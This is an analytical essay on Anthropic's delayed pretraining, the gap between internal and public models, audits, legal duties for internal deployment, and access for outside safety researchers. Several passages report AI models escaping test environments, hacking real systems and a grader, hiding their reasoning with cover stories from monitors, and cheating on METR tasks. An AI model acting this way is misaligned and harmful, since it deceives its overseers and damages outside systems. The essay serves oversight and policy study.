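On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower AI development and described steps that Anthropic had taken on its own. One was a six-week delay in pretraining its next model (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January to improve its security and the model's alignment. Much of the coverage conflated several of these steps. For example, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) described a pause in release, and *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) applied the six weeks to both public release and employees' use.

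Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, separates the measures, which affect the access gap in different ways:

| Measure | What it delays | Likely effect on the access gap |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of the next model starts at least six weeks late | A model that does not exist yet | Little, since staff and customers both wait |
| Anthropic pauses general release of new frontier models | Customers' access to models it has already trained | Wider |
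| Anthropic limits internal deployment of one frontier model | Staff's full use of that model | Narrower |
| Staff wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research | One kind of internal use | Slightly narrower |

Anthropic kept using its models internally during the delay. The pretraining delay affects only the next model. Rojas reports that, according to a footnote by Amodei, smaller-scale internal R&D would continue and would "make up some (but far from all) of the delay". Researchers can therefore keep testing ideas for the next model, presumably with help from the models they already have.

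The announcement does include limits on staff. In a passage that Johnson quotes, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model" while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. The passage doesn't include the model's name or the length of the delay, and "full" implies that some staff were already using it.

The 14-day wait applies after Anthropic trains any model that "advances the frontier", according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. During that time, the company won't use the model for research aimed at improving future models. The rule would presumably allow safety research and ordinary office work, and it doesn't stop researchers from using the previous model. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports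 that Amodei called the wait an experiment that might grow longer. The rule came a few weeks after Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. That question was still open in METR's review of the August risk report.

At the recent pace of about 29 AECI points a year, 14 days of progress comes to 1.1 points, about a fifth of the average gap of 5 points between internal and public models. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days. Sixty days of progress comes to 4.8 points, so if public releases kept to their usual schedule, a 60-day wait would leave Anthropic's capabilities researchers working with models about as good, on average, as the public's. The effect would be uneven because models improve in jumps, and it would disappear if the company also released its models 60 days later.

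The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also tried to estimate what the measures would achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives these median delays to two milestones:

| Measure | Full automation of AI R&D | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

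The forecasts are very uncertain. The estimate for the longer wait also generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. By the same method, the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. If it is roughly right, the pretraining delay, which made the headlines, matters much less than a permanent 14-day rule would.

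Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem alarmed, since Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, according to ABC News. One day's share price is weak evidence of the delay's eventual cost, but the rise is a reason not to treat the delay as proof of commercial sacrifice. Anthropic's decision to move more than 100 technical staff, including senior leaders, from building models to safety and security is probably better evidence of sacrifice, because those people can no longer work full-time on the next model.

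The waiting period is also evidence about Anthropic's motive, because it restricts the company's own capabilities research. But the restriction is small, and so far Anthropic decides for itself when the rule applies.

### What can go wrong inside a company

Keeping a model in-house reduces some risks. Criminals can't ask it to help with an attack, rivals can't collect its answers, and the company knows who is using it and can switch it off. This mostly protects against misuse by outsiders. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility "covers how we use models ourselves, not only what we release".

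Models that a company has not released can still harm people outside it, and the clearest evidence came in the summer of 2026. Johnson reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped from internal test environments, and that some hacked into real systems while trying to complete a task. Mills attributes the attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to unreleased models. Brittney Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, writes that in this attack a swarm of agents went after targets nobody had told them to attack and tried to hack the grader that was scoring their work.

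A model used for AI research may also have more power inside the company than any customer would give it. A customer's coding agent might damage the customer's product, but the same agent at a frontier developer may be able to change training code, choose data for the next model or edit the tests used to judge whether that model is safe. If the agent is misaligned, it could weaken those tests or pass its goals on to its successor. Staff might then use the successor to check the model after that, which would make the original problem harder to find.

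Large-scale use can make even rare failures frequent. Suppose, for illustration, that a company runs 1,000 agents, each taking 500 actions a day, and that one action in a million is seriously harmful. With 500,000 actions a day, the company should expect a harmful one every two days. If its monitoring catches 95% of them, one will get through about every 40 days. A low failure rate in testing may therefore not be enough for agents that work day and night with access to important systems.

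Monitoring may also get harder as models improve. Companies train models partly by rewarding success on tests, and a capable model can learn to get the reward by cheating. To monitor models, staff have relied on the reasoning models write out before acting. According to Mills' sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide that reasoning or give a "cover story" to satisfy whoever is watching.

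A model that outsiders can't buy is also worth stealing, and withholding it keeps its abilities from them only as long as nobody copies the weights. According to Constantin, Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This suggests serious effort, but also that the systems had many weaknesses. Outsiders can't tell from the number alone how many were dangerous or how many remain.

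Even a perfectly obedient model could be dangerous if only a few people control it. Executives or staff could use it to gain an unfair advantage in business or politics, or to break into systems whose owners have no comparable defense. Employees may also find fewer faults than the public would, because a released model has millions of users, including independent researchers trying to break it, while an internal model's faults must be found by staff who need it for their own work. Anthropic took almost a year to fix the missing bioweapon classifiers on its contractors' traffic, although it controlled the system.

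Releasing a dangerous model would not solve these problems, and it could make the risks from hacking or biological weapons much worse. A company that keeps a model internal still has to test it before staff use it, limit what it can access, and stop using it if those controls fail.

### How outsiders could check internal use

The most direct method is to place independent evaluators inside the company. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given "employee-like access" to METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Such evaluators can ask staff what they use a model for and compare the answers with the company's records. They can also notice when daily practice differs from written policy, which an outsider can't do by reading a system card.

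The value of this arrangement depends on what "employee-like" means. Lorica notes that METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems during its eleven-week assessment. Many employees can't see everything either, so evaluators with the access of an average employee could still miss the most sensitive project. Evaluators need access to every model in internal use, a right to ask for records, and protection against being removed if they publish unfavorable findings.

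Rules about timing are easier to check than broad promises to be careful. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes that staff should use a new model only for safety testing until a fixed number of days after the company registers it with an auditor. It would work as follows:

1. During training, the company saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights at that moment.
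2. It computes a hash, a short fingerprint of those exact weights, and sends the hash to the auditor. The auditor does not need the weights themselves.
3. The company tests the checkpoint for the required period, which would start at 10 days and might rise to 90.
4. Staff can then use the checkpoint for other work. An auditor can later compare its hash with the registered one to confirm that it is the same model.

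The company could keep training the model during the wait, because having to stop would give it a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. In an emergency, the auditor could approve early use of a particular checkpoint, for instance to respond to a model that was already causing damage.

This proposal is stricter than Anthropic's 14-day rule, which restricts only capabilities research. It is also easier to enforce, because an auditor does not have to decide whether a task counts as capabilities research. A researcher who uses a new model to speed up a training pipeline might say the work was for a safety experiment, but the same code could later train a stronger model.

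A hash still can't reveal a model that the company never registers, so the auditor would have to compare the registered hashes with records of which models were running on the company's computers. Someone independent would also have to decide when a model is new enough to require a waiting period. Otherwise, the company could make ten small updates, each just below the threshold, and let its staff use every one immediately.

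### What the law requires for internal use

Most AI rules focus on products, because that is where the public encounters a model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper, 2026) identifies three resulting weaknesses in American and European rules. The scope of a law may be unclear for internal models, a company may assess a model only once even though the model keeps changing, and regulators know much less than the company does.

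California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, addresses some of this. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

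SB 53 requires a company to publish a report on a specific model only when it deploys the model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. A model that only staff use doesn't need such a report. The public has no right to see the summaries that companies send to the state, and the law doesn't require a company to disclose how far ahead its internal model is or how much that model speeds up research.

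SB 53 also requires developers to report certain safety incidents within 15 days. These include cases in which a model, outside a test designed to provoke this, deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. This definition fits internal deployment well, but a developer might not have to report that its model hacked another company if the model injured no one and didn't deceive the developer, even though outsiders would want to know.

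The EU AI Act imposes duties on companies that place general-purpose models on the European market. Developers of the most capable models, which the law describes as having systemic risk, must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. It is disputed whether these duties apply to unreleased models.

The argument for exemption is based on a provision that excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. On this reading, a company could use an unreleased model to help build its successor without triggering the law's duties. An explanatory recital also says the duties for models should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

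The argument against is that an internal model stops being merely an object of research once staff rely on it for everyday work. Under the same recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, and a model that helps build a commercial product may well be essential to it. The research exclusion also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. That exception clearly matters if a company deliberately tests an agent on outside systems, but its effect is less clear if an agent escapes from a test that was meant to be contained. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties on their own, so regulators or judges will have to settle the question.

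Timing remains a problem even where the law covers internal use. At 29 AECI points a year, a company's best model could improve by about 7 points between two quarterly summaries, which is more than the average gap between internal and public models. Assessing a model again whenever it becomes substantially more capable, or gets access to more important systems, would be more useful than assessing it only on a fixed schedule.

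Amodei's proposals would go further than current law. The passages Lifland quotes would require companies to assess risks each time they start training a new frontier model or deploying one internally, and would let the government block internal deployment as well as release. Lifland supports this but expects the judgments to be disputed, because the science of measuring these risks is still weak. The government would also need its own access to the evidence, or its decision would depend mostly on what the company chose to report.

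### Secrecy and redaction

Evidence that would let outsiders judge a lab's internal use of its models may also help a rival. Anthropic gave this reason for redacting parts of METR's assessment. METR was able to list important evidence that it could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

Anthropic's concern is reasonable in principle, because a detailed account of how its staff doubled their rate of progress could be more useful to a competitor than access to Fable 5. But if the chance of speeding up other developers is enough to justify a redaction, it will justify hiding almost anything important about AI R&D. As an internal model speeds up research more, the lab has more to hide, but the public also has a greater need to know about it.

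Redaction can also change how the public understands a risk. According to Brinsa, Anthropic admitted only in the private version of its August report that the speedup might be more than twofold. Publishing this would have let the public know that Anthropic might already have crossed a threshold it had set for itself, without revealing anything to rivals about how to train a model.

Long reports don't remove the problem. Anthropic's system cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but Ball quotes Amodei as acknowledging in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Amodei gave this as a reason to have outside evaluators. They can solve the problem only if someone other than the company has a say in what they can publish.

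Companies could publish results, such as the size of the access gap, the date staff got a model and the number of serious incidents, while keeping methods confidential, such as the training technique that produced the gap. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* suggests a similar division for security, in which companies publish a general description and give a government agency the details on request. The same arrangement would work for internal deployment if the agency had staff who could understand the details.

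SB 53 already has useful rules for redactions in the documents companies must publish. A company can remove material for reasons such as protecting trade secrets, public safety or cybersecurity, but it must describe the kind of material it removed, explain why as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. A stronger rule would let an independent evaluator challenge a redaction before publication. It could also set an expiry date for each redaction, since a technique that would help a rival today may be common knowledge in a year.

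### What a company should disclose

For outsiders to judge a model that only insiders can use, the company should publish the following, and give regulators and independent evaluators the supporting records:

- **The gap:** how the best internal and public models score on the same tests, and when each model reached most of the staff and the public.
- **Uses and permissions:** what staff use the model for, whether it helps to build its successor, and whether it can change training code or safety tests.
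- **The reason for withholding it:** who made the decision, and what would have to change before outsiders could use the model.
- **Limits on insiders:** any waiting periods or other restrictions, the exceptions the company has allowed, and who checks compliance.
- **Risk assessments:** the company's conclusions before internal deployment and after major changes, together with an independent evaluator's opinion.
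- **Incidents:** serious failures and near misses during internal use, including those that harmed nobody.
- **Redactions:** the subject of each, the reason for it, who has seen the original, and when the company will publish it.

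## Providing for outside safety researchers

Many outside safety researchers need access to a company's internal model, which even full disclosure about the model would not give them. When a company does release such a model, a limit on its help with AI R&D can still restrict these researchers. The company may have aimed the limit at rivals, but safety researchers train, modify and test models with much the same code as rivals do.

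A researcher may want to know whether removing texts about viruses from the training data keeps a model from learning virology. To find out, the researcher has to pretrain a model on the filtered data, and Anthropic lists pretraining pipelines among its examples of restricted work. Researchers who test auditing methods train a model to have a hidden goal, then check whether an auditor can find it. Interpretability researchers, who study how a model's internal activity produces its answers, often train small networks for comparison. Researchers who measure how well a model does AI R&D have to give it AI R&D tasks.

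### Studying a model and working with it

An outside researcher may want to study the company's model or use it as an assistant for other research. A reply to *Model access for third-parties* drew this distinction and rated the two kinds of access about equally important, though they require different permissions. Researchers testing whether a model deceives its users may need a version without safeguards, but only for a few weeks and a fixed set of tasks. For help with interpretability code, a researcher needs the ordinary model every day, in volume and at an affordable price.

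OpenAI gave METR access of the kind needed for study before it released GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards) and the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. METR used them to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted such attempts:

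| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Too long for METR's tasks to measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust, but an evaluator who could see only which tasks had passed would have arrived at the result in the last row without knowing that anything was wrong. METR's access was limited too. It wrote that this kind of test cannot confirm whether models are just getting better at evading the company's monitoring, because confirming that would require deep access to internal systems.

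It is unclear from the evaluation whether METR may also use the railfree model for its own research. But according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and others have donated access and tokens that METR uses "for evaluations, research, and engineering".

A model that outside researchers can access for study can be nearly useless for helping with their work. Commenters on the forum post recall that around 2023 outsiders could easily get the base version of GPT-4, which had been through pretraining but not the later training that makes a model a good assistant. Most didn't want it. Labs rarely shared versions trained to be helpful but not trained to refuse, which would have suited both study and work.

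Special access for researchers predates the current dispute. According to Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, the company has given selected safety researchers access to Claude since 2022, before it sold the model. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, investigated what access such research requires, because closed release can leave outsiders with too little access for it. Access in 2023 mattered mainly for studying models, but it now also matters as a source of labour, because a model can do a good part of the research.

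### What researchers have reported

Most of the public evidence about Fable 5's effect on safety research comes from comments on *Model access for third-parties*, many of them written around the time the model returned in July. The commenters were self-selected and had used the model only briefly, so their reports show what can go wrong but not how often.

The commenter who called the cybersecurity safeguards a "huge issue" for control research, apparently someone at Redwood Research, said Opus 4.8 had the same problem. Control researchers often have to set up scenarios in which a model tries to break out of its restrictions. If Opus 4.8 also refuses to help with those, it is no use as a fallback for this work.

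Someone at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behaviour, wrote that Apollo did not have access to Fable 5 without the AI R&D classifiers. The METR commenter, who develops evaluation methods but doesn't run the evaluations, said METR had made no public statement about its access, except for models whose evaluations it had already published. METR's access may have improved since then, but the "employee-like access" that Anthropic has given it doesn't necessarily include Fable without the AI R&D limit.

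The Forethought researcher who was blocked "reasonably often" was sure that the cybersecurity and AI R&D safeguards were not responsible, and suspected the biology safeguard in some cases. Another user got a fallback after asking about a Forethought argument that the human brain is undertrained by the standards of AI models. A third tried to reproduce this and found that the safeguard triggered in the app when the model wrote about spiking neural networks, which imitate how brain cells fire, but not in Claude Code or the API. If the biology classifier caused these blocks, an exemption from the AI R&D limit would not have prevented them.

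Two commenters gave almost opposite accounts of using Fable 5 for small-scale AI research. One said it was unusable for some work because it blocked anything involving pretraining, even with toy models. The other had spent about two million tokens on interpretability work with small models such as GPT-2, including untrained networks, and had no trouble, but had taken care to use neutral language. The first commenter later rechecked the blocked prompts and found fewer than they remembered. The prompts were routine questions about a coding project, and something earlier in a long conversation that had begun with Opus had probably triggered the blocks.

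That commenter had also stopped using Fable 5 for this work because they feared it was silently weakening the answers it did give. The hidden limit lasted a few days at most, so in this case the suspicion probably led to more lost research time than the limit itself.

*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that Claude Code recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log event, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had answered. Through the API, they had to choose between scoring a refusal as a failure and retrying with Opus 4.8. Some tried to measure Fable 5 alone, while others measured what a customer would get. Both approaches are reasonable, but their scores are not directly comparable. Testers also could not use Mythos 5 to measure the underlying ability, because Anthropic had not released it publicly.

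Later evidence points to some improvement. In a passage mainly about cybersecurity, Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, although the safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many cyber defenders were seeing high refusal rates across frontier models from several companies.

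Nobody appears to have published a refusal rate for safety research in particular, but it would not be hard to measure. An outside group could collect 400 real requests from finished safety projects, send them to the current model through the API and count the blocks in each category. If the model blocked 20 of them, the rate would be 5%, give or take about 2 percentage points. The group should also count how many projects lost an essential step, because a 5% rate is much more serious if it stops one essential experiment in every project than if it only blocks optional questions.

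### A proposal for equal access

In *Model access for third-parties*, Cleo Nardo argues that selected outsiders should have the same access to models as a lab's staff, and calls this "model access parity". Nardo's deliberately long list of candidates includes evaluators such as METR, Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute, groups like Redwood that develop techniques for labs to adopt, forecasters, academic labs, grantmakers and people working on defences against cyberattacks and pandemics. Nardo leaves open whether giving access to three to five organisations would provide most of the value or whether the whole list needs it.

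The argument is partly about money. Nardo expects philanthropists to be able to spend billions of dollars on AI labour for this work, which would achieve much less if outsiders could buy only an older model. Equal access might then be worth more than increasing outside groups' staff tenfold. The proposal illustrates the stakes with projections from the AI Futures model:

| Forecast date | Insiders' uplift | Outsiders, three months behind | Outsiders, six months behind |
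|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 | 2? | 1.5? |
| February 2029 | 84 | 9 | 3.3 |
| May 2029 | 1,700 | 84 | 9 |

The question marks are Nardo's. In February 2029, insiders are about 9 times as fast as outsiders with a three-month lag (84 ÷ 9) and about 25 times as fast as those with a six-month lag (84 ÷ 3.3).

All of these numbers come from a single curve, insiders' uplift over time, because outsiders with a three-month lag have in February what insiders had in November. Insiders' uplift goes from 3.3 in August 2028 to 9 in November, 84 in February and 1,700 in May, so it grows by factors of 2.7, 9.3 and 20 in successive quarters. The handicap from a six-month lag is the product of two successive quarters' growth (2.7 × 9.3 ≈ 25 in February), so doubling the lag much more than doubles the handicap.

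Nardo assumed that public models would lag by three to six months. The average gap measured in autumn 2026 was closer to two months at Anthropic's recent pace. If uplift grew at a steady rate between November and February, a two-month lag would put outsiders behind by a factor of about 4 in February, rather than 9.

The AI Futures Project also brought its forecast timelines forward in November 2026, so the dates in the table are no longer current. A fixed lag would still set outsiders back further as uplift accelerates, but the figure of 84 is not reliable enough to plan around.

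The table also probably overstates the gap for safety groups, as Nardo acknowledges, and the difference can be very large. Suppose that AI speeds up only part of a group's work, and the rest, such as meeting officials or waiting for experiments, takes as long as before. Using the February 2029 figures:

| Share of work that AI speeds up | Total speedup with the insiders' model | With a three-month lag | With a six-month lag |
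|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84 | 9 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 9.0 | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

A group that spends half its time on work AI can't speed up would lose only about a tenth of its speed to a three-month lag in access, while one that writes and runs code nearly all day would lose much more. So if a lab has to ration access to its best model, it should prioritize groups that build and test things over those that mostly write and advise, assuming their work is equally valuable.

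One reply to the proposal argues that safety staff who expect to keep their access because they work at a lab may have as much reason as outsiders to want a way for outsiders to get access. Only one company can be in the lead when safety work matters most, so most people who work on safety, including those at other frontier labs, will probably be outside it. Even in the leading company, access might shrink to a small group.

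### Five ways to provide access

A lab can give safety researchers more access without releasing an unrestricted model to everyone. The ways to do this suit different kinds of work and carry different risks.

| Remedy | Who decides | Who is left out | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual exemption | The company, case by case | Researchers it doesn't know, and perhaps its critics | Restricted answers, through a careless or stolen account |
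| Trusted access programme | The company under general criteria, sometimes with a government | People who fail the checks, and fields with no programme | The same, from many more accounts |
| Remote access to internals | The company | People who need the weights themselves | Clues to the model's design and training |
| Fine-tuning interface | The company | People who need to change the training process itself | A copy of the model trained to ignore its safeguards |
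| Evaluator access under the EU Code of Practice | The company, within the code's terms | Everyone who isn't evaluating the model | Dangerous abilities of the least restricted version |

Individual exemptions are the quickest to set up. By May 2025, Anthropic was letting some users work without certain classifiers after manually checking whether their organisation was legitimate, how it protected information and whether it followed Anthropic's policies. This works for a known institute, but a doctoral student with a good idea and no security department would find it much harder to qualify.

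Programmes for whole fields can reach more people, and cybersecurity has the most developed ones. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* introduced a scheme with an invite-only option for people who needed more permissive models. Its successor, Daybreak, has two tiers, Blue and Red. According to OpenAI's help page, individuals need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key. Daybreak excludes people under 18 and those in unsupported regions. If someone fails verification, support staff can't override the decision or give details of the checks. According to the same page, Blue users get fewer refusals only with models less capable than Astra, which keeps its standard safeguards for them.

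Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 through two programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for life sciences, and AI safety groups don't obviously belong in either. In July, a commenter who listed the two companies' cybersecurity programmes could not recall an equivalent for AI R&D safeguards. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic promised a broader trusted access programme for Mythos 5 (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026), but the first recipients were cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

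Anthropic's choice of its earlier Glasswing partners shows how a sensible criterion can exclude safety researchers. In a passage quoted by a commenter, the company estimated that, for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Nardo had expected poor security to keep outside groups from getting access. But even a safety group with perfect security would have failed to qualify, because an attack on its code would not disrupt essential services such as electricity. In June, government approval became a further obstacle.

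Remote access to internals helps researchers study a model while its weights stay on the company's computers. The researcher sends those computers a query or a small program and gets back measurements of the model's internal activity. Shevlane suggested special logins that would give researchers deeper access than customers have, and copies of the model from different stages of training so they could see when a behaviour first appeared. The company could limit how much data leaves its servers, though a strict limit would also rule out some experiments.

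A fine-tuning interface lets researchers train a model without having its weights. They send examples and instructions for each step, and the provider's computers update the weights and return the results. Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* describes one for openly available models. Redwood thought the design would make many experiments easier for outsiders and would also let AI companies give fewer of their own researchers direct access to the weights. That second use could make the interface cheaper to offer to outsiders, because a company that wants protection from spies among its employees already has to build tools that are safe for an adversary to use, as noted in the reply about safety staff.

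The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the AI Act, comes closest to an obligation. According to a passage quoted by a commenter, companies that sign it agree to give evaluation teams "adequate access", including, as appropriate, to the version of a model "with the fewest safety mitigations implemented", and must also consider the security risks. This access should help evaluators such as Apollo when they test a model for its developer. It would not help an interpretability group that wants to use Fable 5 to work on its own code, and would probably do little for an evaluator who wants to use the model to build better tests.

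The proposal for equal access is mostly about using models for work, while remote access, fine-tuning and the code mostly help with studying them. A safety group that wants to do both will therefore need an exemption or a trusted access programme as well as access for studying models. The simplest addition to the existing programmes would be one for AI R&D, open to groups that test models or publish safety methods and don't sell their own models.

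### Dependence on the company

A lab that gives outside researchers special access can also take it away, and the researchers know this. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its assessments, which removes one source of pressure. But much of its work depends on access to their models, and losing that access can hurt an evaluator as much as losing a fee.

METR's GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation shows how the terms can matter even when both sides behave well. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the text. The informal understanding was that they would check only for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. But METR acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".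 METR still supported the arrangement as a way to try out methods before adding the friction of formal rules. That is reasonable for an experiment, but readers have to trust OpenAI not to use its power to block conclusions.

Recipients may also hesitate to discuss their access. When another forum user asked whether METR was barred from saying what access it had, the METR commenter thought some of this information could probably be shared but didn't remember the exact policy. If a lab refused access that METR needed, METR would usually say so in its evaluation report, and would tell the government if the refusal meant METR could not rule out an imminent catastrophe. The commenter described METR as generally not very adversarial towards labs.

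Other commenters disagreed about whether recipients should keep quiet about their access. One argued for silence, saying that known recipients become targets for hackers and that labs may grant less access if every grant brings requests from other groups. Another replied that a lab can easily ignore such requests, and that safety groups were making the labs' arguments for them. The second view is more convincing for AI R&D safeguards, because a group can reveal that it has an exemption without revealing its passwords, and outsiders need to know who has access to tell whether the lab favours friendly researchers.

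A company can also withdraw access without intending harm. In August 2026, some individual users lost access to Daybreak Blue. OpenAI confirmed on its help page that it had corrected a technical issue in its verification process and removed their access. It wrote, "This was our error, and we're sorry for the disruption." Affected users could reapply, but approval was not guaranteed.

Three users described losing access in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's user forum. One said they lost access on August 19, after using the model without trouble until the day before. Another, who had been approved for more than a month, reapplied on the support team's advice and learned that the account was now ineligible. Support could not restore the earlier approval or change the new result. The faulty process may have wrongly approved some people,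 so some of the new refusals may have been correct, but applicants had no way to find out.

Nothing suggests that OpenAI was punishing anyone, and the users in the thread don't say that they do AI safety research. Still, a safety research group that has built an evaluation around a special model could lose weeks of work because of a mistake in an identity check. If the group had recently criticised the company, it would also have to wonder whether the company had blocked it deliberately.

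Researchers can also get access to a lab's models by taking a job there, but this makes them even more dependent on the lab. In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had accused it of putting its corporate interests before safety, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026). OpenAI said they had violated its protocols for sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). Whichever account is right, researchers who join a lab to use its models can lose that access if they are fired.

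Written terms would reduce the problem. The company could promise to give a month's notice before withdrawing access unless there is an emergency, to state its reason, and to let the recipient finish work in progress. The agreement could also protect the recipient's right to disclose what access it has and to complain about it publicly. Shevlane suggests having a trusted and neutral third party decide which uses of a model to permit. This would go further, because the company could no longer quietly drop a critic. The third party would need enough technical knowledge to judge research proposals, and some power over a company that refused to comply.

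Outsiders can avoid the dependence by working with models whose weights are public. METR evaluated DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 without the company's involvement. But the best open models are some months behind the best closed ones, so researchers who rely on them stay independent without closing the access gap.

### How widely to grant exemptions

Most safety research may never trigger the AI R&D limit. Anthropic reported at launch that all of Fable 5's safeguards together triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and its estimate for the AI R&D limit alone was far lower. Reading papers, analysing results, writing and conceptual work should rarely involve a pretraining pipeline, and one commenter used two million tokens on interpretability work without being blocked. A lab could reasonably ask for evidence of a serious problem before building a special programme.

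In Interconnects, Nathan Lambert accepted that the limit would affect only a small percentage of users, but argued that people who build and explain AI outside the few frontier labs are crucial to keeping the technology safe.

Exemptions carry risks. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that a model had gone beyond the intended boundaries during recent cybersecurity evaluations at two outside testing partners. OpenAI attributed the incidents to a combination of test configurations, controls and the growing abilities of its models. In such evaluations, safeguards are sometimes lowered deliberately to measure what a model can do. The partners were specialists with good reason to be careful, so a less experienced group with the same access might do worse.

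The risk also grows with the number of recipients. Suppose each exempted organisation has an independent 3% chance a year of losing control of its access to a thief or dishonest employee. The chance of at least one such loss in a year is then 14% with five organisations and 70% with forty. This is a good reason to find out whether Nardo's three to five priority groups would capture most of the benefit before extending access to the whole list.

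These leaks would add to a risk the company already takes with its own staff. According to the reply that discussed fine-tuning, the company could keep the actual risk from rising much if only one outsider had access for every five employees who did. If every person is equally likely to cause a leak, that ratio adds 20% to the expected number of leaks. If outsiders are three times as likely to cause one because their security is weaker, they add 60%, which a lab might well refuse to accept. The company could lower that figure by having outsiders work on its own machines or in a secure office.

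The damage a stolen account could do depends on which safeguards the company has lifted for it. An interpretability group needs the AI R&D limit lifted but has no use for help with viruses or hacking. A thief who stole its account would get better help with training models, which is valuable to a rival but can't directly hurt anyone. A group studying AI control may also need the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and a thief could do far more damage with that account. If the company exempted every group from all safeguards, it would risk the worst case with every account.

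A lab should therefore grant permission by subject and by project. OpenAI's Daybreak already works partly this way in the API, where an organisation's owner turns it on for a named project and developers have to ask for it in each request. A version for AI research could switch off only the AI R&D classifier, keep the biology and cybersecurity safeguards in place, record the requests for later review and expire when the project ends. For most safety groups, the remaining danger would be that a rival gets some help with AI research. Fewer groups also need the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and the lab could vet those groups much more strictly.

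## Checking competition law and fairness

If a company denies access to outsiders who are building rival models, its access policy also has to comply with competition law. That law mostly protects markets, so a company can obey it and still treat particular customers unfairly.

### One company's refusal to help its rivals

American law gives companies wide freedom to choose their customers. Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, makes it illegal to monopolise a market or attempt to. A monopoly is illegal only if the company gained or kept it through anticompetitive conduct, and refusing to deal with a rival rarely counts. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competition And Monopoly* describes the few cases in which it has. The department withdrew this 2008 report the next year, so it is a useful guide to the cases but not to current policy.

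The best-known exception is *Aspen Skiing* (1985). One company owned three of the four ski areas in Aspen, Colorado, and a smaller company owned the fourth. They sold a joint pass to all four until the larger company ended the arrangement. It then refused to sell lift tickets to its rival, even at the full retail price, and turned away skiers whose coupons from the rival were worth as much as a ticket. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the larger company. A business that gives up immediate sales for no good reason may be trying to weaken a competitor and recover the money later.

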